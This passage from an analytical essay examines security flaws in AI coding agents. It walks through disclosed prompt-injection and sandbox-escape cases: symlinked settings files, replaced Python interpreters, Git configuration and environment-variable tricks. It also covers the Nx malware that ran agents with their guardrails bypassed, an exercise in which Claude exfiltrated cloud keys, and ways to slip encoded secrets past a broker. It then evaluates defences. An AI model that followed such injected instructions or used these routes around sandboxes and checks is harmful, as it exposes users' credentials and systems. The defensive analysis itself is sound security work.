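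In Claude Code's case, the model's visible reasoning described the settings file as "actually a zsh configuration file" (zsh is a common shell). The dialog showed the user only a request to edit `project_settings.json`, although the program that drew it had access to this information.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Wiz calls their response quick, although each took roughly three months. Augment and the maker of Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix when Wiz published in July 2026. Anthropic rejected the report, saying the attack was outside its threat model because the user had confirmed that she trusted the directory and had then approved the edit. Wiz replies that this consent means little if the dialog names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument, because a person can trust a project enough to work on it without agreeing to let its author edit her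 login settings.

Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. But Wiz says it tested version 2.1.42, which should already have had the warning. Perhaps the early warning covered fewer cases. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 on do resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

### Files that another program runs later

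A sandbox that blocks writes outside the project folder would have stopped Wiz's attack, but the folder also contains files that other programs run. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote something that a trusted program outside it would later run, load or treat as safe.

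One of the findings concerns Python virtual environments, which are folders that give a project its own packages and its own Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* that Cursor's sandbox on macOS kept the agent from writing to the home directory but treated everything in the project as if nothing would run it. Microsoft's Python extension for the editor runs outside the sandbox. It looks for interpreters in the project and runs the ones it finds.

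A stranger's text leads the sandboxed agent to replace the interpreter, which the sandbox permits because the file is in the project. The extension then runs the replacement with the user's full privileges. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217*, the US government's entry for the flaw, confirms that this allowed arbitrary commands to run on the user's machine and lists 3.1.2 as the first fixed version of Cursor.

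Other findings work the same way with different files. Cursor protected the usual location of a repository's Git configuration, but Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, found that Git could keep the same information elsewhere, and Cursor's own Git integration would act on it. In Antigravity, the agent could write an editor task that the editor later ran automatically. Cursor and OpenAI patched their flaws. Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity findings because it considered them difficult to exploit, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them.

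Google's reason was that an attack needs social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing an injection. The second condition is a real obstacle to attackers only when the model is good at resisting injections, since the programmer with the failing test met it by downloading someone else's project.

Cohen and colleagues, who work for a company that sells software for monitoring these handoffs, conclude that an agent that can write the future inputs of other programs "was never sandboxed in the first place". That claim is too strong. The sandbox kept the agent from directly reading or changing files in the home directory, and the attacker needed a second program to get around it. But they are right that the folder boundary is weaker than it looks, because the programmer will run the test she asked her agent to repair once the agent is done. Commey concedes that no rule about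 files can deal with this kind of handoff and that only a review of the change can.

### Approving one thing and running another

An attacker can also change something after the user has approved it. In 2025, Codex CLI could start outside tools listed in a project's configuration. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI command injection vulnerability* explains that Codex tied its trust to the configuration's location, not its contents. An attacker who could change the project could therefore add a harmless entry and later replace it with a malicious command, and Codex would not ask for approval again.

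An attacker can also change what a command does before the user approves it. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor involving environment variables, which are settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts. Cursor ran some of the shell's built-in commands for changing these settings without asking, even if the user's list of pre-approved commands was empty. Injected text could therefore get the agent to change a setting silently. When the user later approved an ordinary command such as `git branch`, the altered setting made it run the attacker's code. Reading the command correctly didn't protect the user, because what it did also depended on the setting.

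### Five gaps between a name and an object

Commey sorts the attacks into five kinds. The last column lists the cases described above, including two approval cases that he does not discuss.

| Kind of gap | What the check examines | What determines the effect | Disclosed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | The path in the request | The file that the operating system opens | Linked settings file in six assistants |
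| Command arguments | The name of the command | What its options make it do | `git show` in Codex |
| Repository configuration | A routine Git command | Commands in whatever configuration Git finds | Nested repository in Copilot CLI |
| Files handed to other tools | Whether the file is in the project | The program that later runs or obeys the file | Python interpreter in Cursor |
| Approvals | The request the user saw | The state of files and settings when it runs | Changed configuration in Codex, altered environment in Cursor |

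In each row, one program checks the request and another carries it out. An attacker looks for a request that the two will interpret differently. Codex treated `git show` as harmless, but Git acted on the entire command. Cursor's sandbox treated the Python interpreter as a file in an approved folder, but the extension treated it as a program.

Symbolic links are among the easier gaps to close, because a harness can resolve them before it prompts the user, as several of the assistants now do. But a file can have a second name without a symbolic link. A hard link gives a file another name with no visible pointer to the first, and the default macOS file system treats `.ENV` and `.env` as the same file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), which examines how to hide part of a research project from a coding agent, points out that Git can print an earlier revision of a protected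 file. A rule that blocks the file's path doesn't cover that copy.

When files are handed to other tools, the defender needs to know which ones those tools will run. Commey acknowledges that his own rules for identifying these files are a list that somebody must maintain. Seven of the eight flaws he found while building a system to close these gaps were of the same kind, which suggests such gaps are easy to create even for someone looking for them.

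Some escapes do not fit the scheme. In one finding by Cohen and colleagues, agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could contact Docker, a background service that runs programs in isolated environments and has more authority than a sandboxed agent. They could reach Docker because the sandbox allowed access to it, not because anyone misread a name. In another finding, Antigravity's sandbox permitted everything that its rules did not forbid, and the rules did not cover some features of macOS. Like Hardy's list of forbidden file names, such a set of rules is never complete.

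### Which attacks follow Hardy's pattern

At Tymshare, the operating system opened the file that the compiler's user had named but relied on the wrong permission. With Wiz's link, the user had permission to change both files, but the dialog named the wrong one. Following a name to the file it refers to protects against the link but would not have saved Tymshare's billing records. The hat-switching repair that would have saved them wouldn't protect against the link.

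In both faults, names are passed separately from permissions, which was Hardy's complaint. An agent that held only a capability to the project folder could not follow the link to the login file, because the link supplies a path but no permission to use it.

The `git show` attack comes closest to the original confused deputy story. OpenAI exempted `git show` from the sandbox so that it could display past changes, much as Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write statistics. In both cases, someone could misuse the special permission to write to another file by choosing where the output went. The `git show` command also had two sources of authority, since it could rely on either the sandbox's ordinary permissions or the exemption. Unlike the Tymshare user, the attacker acted through a model, which might have refused.

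In the Python interpreter case, the editor's extension is the confused deputy, and the agent is in the position of the Tymshare user. The agent's sandbox blocks it from accessing the user's home directory, but the extension has permission to access that directory and runs what the agent left for it. This fits the narrow definition of a confused deputy.

The same holds for Docker. Sandboxing an agent therefore creates new opportunities for confused deputies, because every program outside the sandbox now has authority that the agent lacks. Without a sandbox, the agent could already do anything those programs could do under the user's account, so it had no reason to go through them.

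In Wiz's attack, as in the failing test, the agent is a confused deputy only under the broad definition, because the user is allowed to edit her own login file. The nested repository is closer to a Trojan horse. Its configuration is in effect a small program written by a stranger, and Git runs it under the user's account even though no one has misled the agent.

### The Nx packages

The August 2025 compromise of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, led to theft from real victims. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August someone published malicious versions there. Kurmi (2025) dates the start to about 10:32 pm UTC and reports that they stayed online for just over five hours.

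An npm package can include a script that runs automatically after installation, with the authority of the person installing it. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes how the script in the malicious Nx package searched the machine for secrets and tried to use the Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line agents for the search if any were installed. According to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package*, the script started the agents with options that bypassed their guardrails and had them scan the file system for sensitive data.

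Several security companies agree that the malware called the agents, but how much the agents contributed is less certain. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) says only that the malware "attempted" to use them. *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* gives GitGuardian's count of 2,349 leaked secrets, most of them keys and tokens for GitHub, and Wiz's finding that 90% of more than 1,000 leaked GitHub tokens still worked. A second wave hit more than 400 users and organizations. These figures cover the whole attack, including whatever the script found by itself, so they can't show how many secrets the agents found. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI tools in this way, while Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first.

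The malware started the agent and supplied its instructions, so the harness received them as user input. The malware could also switch off the permission prompts, because a program that starts an agent sets the agent's options. The attack differed from the prompt injection in the failing test because the user had not asked the agent for anything.

The agent was not a confused deputy here, because the malware gained no authority from it. The malware was already running under the victim's account and could open the files itself. The agent let it look for secrets without a fixed list of places to search. The broad definition seems to fit, since the malware's author had no right to read the victim's files, the agent did, and the author's text led the agent to them. But the definition would then also fit the ordinary command for copying files whenever malware used it to copy somebody's keys.

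The malicious package was therefore a Trojan horse that used an agent already on the victim's machine as a tool. If the victim had installed the package in a sandbox, but its script could still start an agent outside, the script would lack permission to read her keys and the agent would have it. The agent would then be a deputy in much the same sense as Hardy's compiler.

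## How much can least privilege limit an agent with a shell?

One defense is to keep an agent away from files its task doesn't need. The standard statement of this defense, the principle of least privilege, comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It doesn't make errors rarer, but limiting the damage is useful for agents because nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to a setup guide.

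Saltzer and Schroeder also said that a program should have no access by default, and that someone should then grant what it needs. If that person forgets a grant, the program stops working and somebody notices. When a program starts with full access instead, nobody may notice a forgotten prohibition until an attacker finds it.

By these rules, the programmer with the failing test would only let her agent read and change the project and run its tests. It doesn't need her credentials file. The hard part is writing down these permissions before the work starts, in a form that a computer can enforce.

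### A job described in one sentence

To apply least privilege, somebody has to know what the job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and can list the permissions it needs, and other people can check that list against the code. An agent's job is described only by a sentence in ordinary language, and there is no finished program to check the permissions against.

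In their example, a user asks a browser agent to report in a comment on issue 745 of a software project that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have no other access to the site. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs permission to write, so it needs a new set of permissions. By now its context contains the text of the issue, which a stranger may have written. If software works out the new permissions from that context, the stranger can influence them. Clearing the context first prevents this, but the agent loses everything it has learned.

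"Fix the failing test" is even more open-ended. The agent may discover that a package is missing and that it must contact a package registry, or that the test expects a database on another machine. It learns this by reading the project, where the stranger also claims that setup requires the credentials file.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this difficulty. They thought it relatively easy to design a system with fixed permissions, and wrote that much of the complexity comes from letting running programs request changes to them.

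### Predicting what a task needs

One approach is to predict the permissions a task needs from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything else. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on office tasks at an invented company, with 15 possible permissions such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. A small classifier trained on 500 tasks and tested on another 100 withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples instead of training, withheld a necessary permission in 11% and granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

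Noyan decided in advance that a model would be fit for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and precision, the share of grants that were correct, averaged at least 0.90 across the permissions. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings he tried. The predictions did remove a lot of surplus authority. By his measure, which gives riskier permissions more weight, restricting each department to its usual permissions eliminated 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The higher figure also counts permissions the classifier removed by mistake.

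Office tasks are also easier to restrict than the programmer's, because permission to read a database has a fairly stable meaning, whereas permission to use a shell covers almost everything. A classifier that sees only "fix the failing test" can't be misled by the guide's false claim about the credentials, but it also lacks the guide's accurate information.

*Aletheia* (2026) instead tests by experiment whether a task needs a permission. It examines rule files, which describe a repository's conventions and procedures to coding agents. A language model translates a rule file into a list of the permissions it requests. The framework then runs the same task in a sandbox with and without one of those permissions. If both results pass the functional tests, the task didn't need the permission, and the framework flags the file as suspicious. This check would probably flag the stranger's passage,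 because the agent can repair the test without reading the credentials. But the method needs a task with a clear test of success and an extra run for each permission.

A developer can also train the model to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, did this with a small model and report that errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Their training relied on someone having already defined how much authority was sufficient for each task, which is the difficult part. Training also changes only what the model tends to do, so Tu and Tu present their method as a complement to permission gates and similar limits.

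### Permission to run Python

Even if someone knew exactly which programs the task needed, the agent would have to be able to run the Python interpreter, because the project's tests are in Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it is given. With a few lines of Python, the agent can read any file that the programmer can read, delete her photographs, or contact a server. Commey points out that no check on an interpreter's arguments can make it safe.

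Limiting the agent's shell to the project's test command doesn't help much. The agent's job is to edit the project, so it can add code that reads the credentials file to a test and then run the tests. The developer wants the agent to be able to both edit tests and run them.

A list of permitted programs is therefore a poor guide to what those programs will do. A useful limit has to apply to the running process and everything it starts. Restrictions that covered only an agent's file tool failed when Li and colleagues sent the same write through the shell. Operating systems can enforce such limits, but whoever sets them still has to decide how much authority to leave the process.

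### Everything the user can do

The simplest arrangement gives the agent all of the programmer's authority and relies on the model to use it well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a failure of this arrangement in an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, and the employee ran it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the file that stores Amazon cloud keys, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

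This resembles the passage in the programmer's setup guide, except that the employee supplied the instructions as a user, so checking whether the user wanted the action would not have stopped it. The 96% success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often instructions in a file would succeed. But Anthropic concludes that only limits on where the agent can send data and which files it can read would have worked, and that conclusion applies to both cases.

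Coding agents can also hand part of a job to sub-agents, and Li and colleagues found that these inherit the main agent's permissions. A sub-agent that only needs to read a web page can then do everything the main agent can.

### File limits and network limits

An agent in a sandbox still runs under the programmer's account but has only part of her authority. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox Claude Code has for its shell commands. By default, a command can write only inside the folder where the agent is working, but it can read nearly the whole computer. To reach the internet, it must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The operating system applies these limits to any program the command starts, so a Python script can't escape them by starting another script.

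Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Without a network limit, an agent influenced by an attacker could read the user's login keys and send them out. Without a file limit, it could change a file outside its folder, such as a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, and so get a program outside the sandbox to connect to the network for it.

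In the failing-test example, the default settings let a command read the credentials file, even though it is outside the project. The proxy then blocks the upload or prompts the programmer to approve it, because the stranger's address isn't on the approved list. She can get much closer to least privilege by adding a rule that stops commands from reading anything in her home directory except the project, so that the command can't read the credentials in the first place.

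Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the sandbox's limits can run without approval. Fewer prompts may reduce approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But the figure doesn't show how much safer sandboxing made users, because it counts prompts rather than attacks and comes from staff at the company that makes the product.

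The sandbox also has gaps that matter to anyone relying on it:

- It covers shell commands only. Claude Code's own file tools, its hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and the servers that provide extra tools run directly on the user's machine. If one of those servers can post messages, the agent could read the credentials with a command and pass them to the server, unless a permission rule or prompt stops it.
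- If a sandboxed command fails, the model may propose running it again without the sandbox. The user then has to approve it, so a persuasive passage in a guide gets another chance.
- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. This is the kind of default that Saltzer and Schroeder advised against, although a setting changes it.

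Anthropic suggests covering the other tools by running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox, a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Its Claude Cowork product, for people who aren't programmers, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside it. This is a strong boundary, but companies found that their own security tools couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

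### An account for the agent

In October 2025 Microsoft announced that Windows would let agents have their own accounts, like family members who share a computer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares giving an agent access to a file with sharing the file with family or coworkers. The agent starts with limited permissions, which the user can revoke.

The agent works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in her own. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six folders in the user's profile that an agent can request: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview versions, the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow access to these folders, decide each time, or never allow it. The agent can also open any folder that every account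 on the machine can access. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on.

Under this arrangement, the agent could not read the programmer's credentials file, which sits in her home directory outside the six folders. But if she had left a key in Downloads, an agent with access to the folders could read it. She can grant access only to all six folders together, so an agent that needs one project in Documents also gets access to her photographs. Tymshare's compiler had a similar problem, because it had a license for a whole directory when it needed one file.

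A separate account also makes it possible to tell the agent's actions from the programmer's in a log. Windows attributes the agent's actions to the agent's own account. Microsoft also says that an agent must not have more permissions than the user who started it. That rule would prevent the narrow kind of confused deputy, such as an assistant that can open a salary database closed to the employee using it.

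But the account doesn't distinguish the programmer's requests from the stranger's. It also doesn't by itself restrict which servers a program can contact, so anything the agent can read may still leave the machine.

Microsoft addressed that second weakness at its Build conference in June 2026. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that lets developers declare an agent's limits and has Windows enforce them. MXC initially offers two main kinds of isolation. Session isolation runs the agent under a separate account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input. Process isolation leaves the agent in the user's own environment but restricts which files and network domains it can access.

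Although Microsoft gave agents their own accounts, it recommends sandboxing coding agents with process isolation, because programmers need quick responses. It says that GitHub's Copilot CLI has adopted this approach. Microsoft also plans very small virtual machines for riskier work, noting research in which language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

The three arrangements would treat the stranger's passage differently if the model followed it:

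| Arrangement | Can the agent read the credentials file? | Can it send the file to the stranger's address? | Whose account appears in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's full authority | Yes | Yes | Hers |
| Claude Code's command sandbox, default settings | Yes | Not from a sandboxed command, unless she approves the address | Hers |
| Windows agent account | No, unless the file is in a folder the agent can open | The account alone doesn't prevent it | The agent's |

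Companies haven't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit her permissions. Anthropic suspects the answer is a blend. Cowork already works somewhat like this. Each session gets its own limited token (a string that proves its right to use a service), which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's account.

### A broker between the agent and the machine

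Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, goes further than any of these products. The agent has almost no authority except to load its own software and send requests to a broker, which is an ordinary program outside the sandbox. It can't open the project's files directly. Commey assumes that an attacker already controls the model and all the code around it.

If the agent wants to read a file, run a program or contact a server, the following happens:

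1. The agent sends the broker a signed request. The signature keeps another program on the same machine from posing as this agent.
2. The broker works out what the request actually refers to. For a file, it follows any links and notes the number that identifies the real file on the disk. For a program, it finds the exact executable, and for a web request, the exact host and port.
3. The broker applies its policy to that object, not to the name in the request. It refuses files outside the project. It allows most files inside, but asks for a person's approval before reading likely credentials or writing files that other programs run later.
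4. If the request needs approval, the reviewer sees the real object. The approval expires after ten minutes, works once, and covers only that object in its current state.
5. The broker carries out the operation itself. For a file, it checks again that it has reached the one it authorized.
6. The broker records the request and its outcome in a signed log, which the agent can't alter unnoticed.

Step 4 includes the condition about the current state because of a flaw in an earlier version. An agent could get approval to commit a typo fix to the project's history, add a back door to the same commit, and then use the approval. The broker now compares the commit with the one the reviewer saw.

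These steps would not be enough if the agent could have the broker run Python without restrictions, so the broker translates its file rules into a sandbox for every program it starts. The agent can't use a script to read a file that the broker wouldn't let it read directly. These programs also have no network access and can't start other programs. Where the broker would wait for a person's approval, the sandbox refuses, because a running program can't request approval.

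Like Tymshare's compiler, the broker has more authority than the program making the request and receives names from that program. But Tymshare's system allowed a write if either the user or the compiler had permission. Commey's broker applies only the agent's rules, although the broker's own account could open far more.

In the failing-test example, the broker would refuse to read the credentials, because they are outside the project, and would refuse to send anything to the stranger's address, because it isn't on its list. If the programmer had kept her keys in a file inside the project, the broker would ask her before letting the agent read it.

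### What the broker stopped

Commey tested the design against 74 scripted attacks. Each included a check for whether the attack had succeeded, such as whether a secret marker had reached a server or a program had run outside the sandbox. He compared his system with simpler ones. One used a list of permitted tools, paths and hosts, like those agents use in their default modes. Another added a sandbox for commands, which blocked network access and writes outside the project but allowed reading anywhere.

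| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks held for review | Harmless operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist with command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker, agent not confined | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Broker and confined agent | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The fourth row shows why the agent itself needs a sandbox to keep it from bypassing the broker, as it did in ten of the twelve successful attacks. For example, the unconfined agent read the login key directly or edited the approvals file to approve its own request.

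The suite also included the mechanisms of ten attacks that researchers had disclosed against real agents. The allowlist stopped none of them and the command sandbox stopped four. The full system blocked seven and held the other three for review.

These results are promising, but they come from a preprint by one author who tested his own system with his own attacks. The comparison also somewhat favors his system. Eleven of the 74 attacks target the handling of signed requests and approvals, and the simpler configurations fail against all eleven, unsurprisingly, since the allowlist has no approval step. The command sandbox still fails against 45 of the other 63, so the gap remains large. But that sandbox only approximates the ones in commercial products. Claude Code's users, for example, can forbid reading the home directory, which would protect them better against some of the attacks.

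The system blocked 58 attacks, but the 14 it held for review could still succeed if the reviewer approves them. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, a larger increase than when he removed any other defense. Much of the protection therefore depends on a person reading the request and refusing it.

New code is a risk too. In its own products, Anthropic found that established tools such as virtual machines held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed. The broker is also new, but its trusted code is only 3,164 lines, few enough for someone to review. Nobody has yet reported using it with a commercial agent. The tests covered one small Python project on a Mac, and Commey acknowledges that he kept finding new ways to disguise a file as he extended the test suite.

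### What the limits cost

The broker allowed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight requests for approval. It completed only four of seven workflows, each of which required the agent to finish a series of operations, while the simpler configurations completed everything.

The two scores differ partly because a workflow fails if any step fails, so a limit that rarely blocks a single operation can often block a whole job. The failed workflows involved setting up a Python virtual environment, building software with a program that starts other programs, and using a Git option that commits every changed file at once. Commey's system excludes the Git option on purpose, and an agent can commit the files another way. The other two failures are more serious because programmers do these things constantly. If the failing test started a second process, as many tests do, the agent couldn't run it.

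Delays matter less because they are negligible compared with the time a model needs to write its next command. A request that does nothing took 4 milliseconds, and starting Python took about 26 milliseconds instead of 8.

At a rate of eight approvals per 46 operations, a task with several hundred tool calls would interrupt the programmer dozens of times. She could relax the rules, for instance by letting the agent commit to a scratch copy of the project without asking, but each exception gives some authority back to the agent. If the system asks too often or blocks too much, she may turn it off and go back to the simplest arrangement.

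### An allowed destination

Both attacks that beat the full system sent a secret to a server on the approved list. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but one attack encoded the key in Base64 and the other sent it in two halves. Commey included them to show that the guarantee covers where data can go but not what the data contains.

Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem confinement, which they defined as letting a borrowed program use data while making sure it can't release the information. An ordinary sandbox doesn't achieve this if the agent can both read a secret and send something out.

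Cowork had this weakness, which an outside researcher reported to Anthropic. In the reported attack, an attacker plants a file in a user's folder. The file contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder, and uses the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's servers. The proxy allows the upload because the domain is approved, which in effect approves every operation that anyone can perform there. Anthropic's fix allows only requests that carry the session's own token.

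That domain was the only one Cowork had to reach, because the model runs there. Any agent that uses a model on someone else's servers must be able to reach at least one outside destination, and most coding agents need more. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data escape, since anyone can have a GitHub account. Its proxy also allows or blocks connections based on the host name a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.

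Designers can restrict these exits. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the key to the user's GitHub account stays outside the sandbox. A proxy attaches the key only after checking details such as whether the agent is pushing to the configured branch. Commey suggests dividing the work so that no agent has both sensitive data and a way to send it out. This is easy for the failing test, because the agent can repair the code without seeing the credentials.

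Deploying the project does require the programmer's cloud keys, but a proxy could hold them and attach them to approved requests, as with GitHub. A stranger's text could then no longer be used to steal the keys, but it could still get the agent to deploy a version with a back door, or to delete a server, if the proxy allows those operations. The request would look valid, since it would come from the right session and be for something the programmer sometimes does want. Refusing it would require information about whether she or the stranger had asked for it.

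## Can each action be authorized by where the request came from?

Under a rule that David C quotes from Willison and Bista, a model that has processed a party's text keeps only the privileges that party has. This avoids the need to know whether the programmer or a stranger asked for a deployment. In his example, random outsiders can't use a company's privileged tools, so a model that reads their emails shouldn't be able to either.

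### Acting with the stranger's privileges

The rule reverses the mistake in Tymshare's operating system, which allowed a write if the user *or* the compiler had permission. Let U(*a*) mean that the user may take action *a*, and S(*a*) that the stranger whose text the agent has read may take it. The agent may then act only if

U(*a*) and S(*a*).

Suppose the agent has read the setup guide and proposes to open the credentials file. U is true and S is false, so the system refuses. Nobody has to spot the malicious passage, and the refusal doesn't depend on how the model responded to it.

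The same check also blocks the repair. The stranger has no permission to change files or run programs on her machine, so S is false for those actions too. Strangers also wrote the failing test, so reading it takes away the agent's authority to fix it.

The programmer could relax the rule by treating the project's contributors as entitled to change files and run programs only inside the project folder. The agent could then make the repair but not open the credentials. This is close to a sandbox around the folder, except that the agent has her full authority until it reads something a contributor wrote.

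That exception matters if the agent reads the credentials first, perhaps to check that a login works, and the setup guide afterwards. The keys are then already in the prompt, and the agent only has to send them to the stranger's address. The stranger may contact his own server whenever he likes, so U and S are both true. Limiting what strangers can influence (integrity) doesn't by itself limit who can learn a secret (confidentiality), so a system has to keep track of both.

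*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this in a system named ELBA. The agent acts by writing short programs, and each running program has a label that records whose data it has read. Once a program has fetched a page from an untrusted site, any attempt it makes to write to a more trusted place fails with an error. To keep one web page from disabling the whole agent, ELBA can have a sub-agent do the reading, so that only the sub-agent's label changes. The main agent receives the answer sealed. It can pass the answer to a tool, which checks the label, but it can't look inside without lowering its own privileges.

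The researchers tested ELBA on Slack errands from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data agents read. All four models resisted every standard attack without any policy, so the researchers simulated a stronger one. Whenever a sub-agent's input contained an injection, they removed its real task and left the attacker's text as its whole prompt. Between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded without the rule, depending on the model. With the rule, none of the 735 attempts on each model succeeded, although the researchers had to overrule the benchmark's scorer in 29 runs, which they reviewed by hand.

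The rule that protected the agents also reduced how many tasks they completed. Under attack, they completed between 494 and 558 of 735 tasks without the rule and between 294 and 351 with it, a drop of between a third and 44%, depending on the model.

### A plan written before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps strangers' text away from the model that chooses the actions. It develops a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to act and another to read. It handles a request like this:

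1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It hasn't seen any untrusted content, so a stranger can't influence which calls the program contains.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as finding a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a separate model that has no tools. The planning model knows the name of the variable that holds the answer, but not the answer.
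3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources. A date from a stranger's email has the stranger as a source, and so does anything the program computes from that date.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the values in the call with a policy, and refuses the call if they don't comply.

Suppose the programmer asks such a system to set up the project, and the planning model writes this program:

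```
guide   = read_file("SETUP.md")
command = reader("Which setup command does this guide give?", guide)
run_shell(command)
```

The reading model may follow the stranger's passage and return a command that uploads the credentials file. But the interpreter has labeled `command` as coming from the guide, so a policy against running commands from untrusted sources stops it at the last line, before anything opens the file. If the planning model had left out that line, the stranger could not have added it, and the file would also have stayed unopened.

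The policy also blocks the guide's legitimate setup commands, because they have the same label. Repairing the test is harder still. The planning model has to write its program without access to the test, so it must leave the diagnosis to the reading model, and the corrected code comes back with the strangers' label. Running the tests then means running code that strangers may have influenced. A policy can forbid this, which leaves the test broken, or allow it and rely on a sandbox to contain the code.

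Zhou and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the Slack errands. Like ELBA, it resisted all 105 standard attacks in every setting. The table shows how many of the 21 errands each system completed without an attack, with the range across the four models.

| System | With policy checks | Without policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 4–6 of 21 | 13–17 of 21 |
| ELBA | 8–10 of 21 | 14–18 of 21 |

On these errands, most of the loss came from the policy checks, since CaMeL without them did about as well as ELBA without them. ELBA's advantage with the checks on is less certain because its designers ran the comparison, the sample is small, and each system enforces its own policies. ELBA also took about three times as long, because its agents write new programs as they learn more. That flexibility would probably matter more for debugging than for Slack errands, which are easier to plan in advance.

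Other researchers have kept CaMeL's separation between control and data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists DRIFT, ACE and PFI as systems in which the agent's core logic comes only from the trusted side.

### Blocking a dangerous combination

A milder policy lets the agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once untrusted input and sensitive data have both entered its context. When *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this policy, the agents completed every harmless task, though with only five trials for each configuration.

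Under a similar policy for all outgoing data, the programmer's agent could read the setup guide and repair the test. Once it had also read the credentials, it could no longer send anything out. This would hold whichever it read first, which fixes the flaw in the privilege rule. But the policy would also block her deployment if the agent handled the keys itself, because deploying requires both her keys and the strangers' code.

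It is hard to define when one piece of data has influenced another. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agent programs, criticizes the guarantee of FIDES, an information-flow system from 2025. FIDES tracks secrets that a program copies, but its guarantee ignores choices that the program makes because of a secret. Suppose an agent visits one page if the first digit of a key is even and another page if it is odd. The agent hasn't sent any part of the key, but the owner of the pages learns whether the first digit is even or odd. An attacker could reconstruct the whole key by repeating this with other questions about it.

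### Checking only the destination

OpenAI's Safe Url is much narrower. OpenAI reasons that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (a source) and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink). Safe Url guards one kind of sink, the transfer of information from a conversation to a third party. It covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research.

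The check doesn't depend on who asked for the transfer, so it can catch an overeager agent as well as one hijacked by a prompt injection. An agent that has read a stranger's page also doesn't have to lose all its tools. OpenAI says that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to extract information in this way, and that the model usually refuses before the check is needed.

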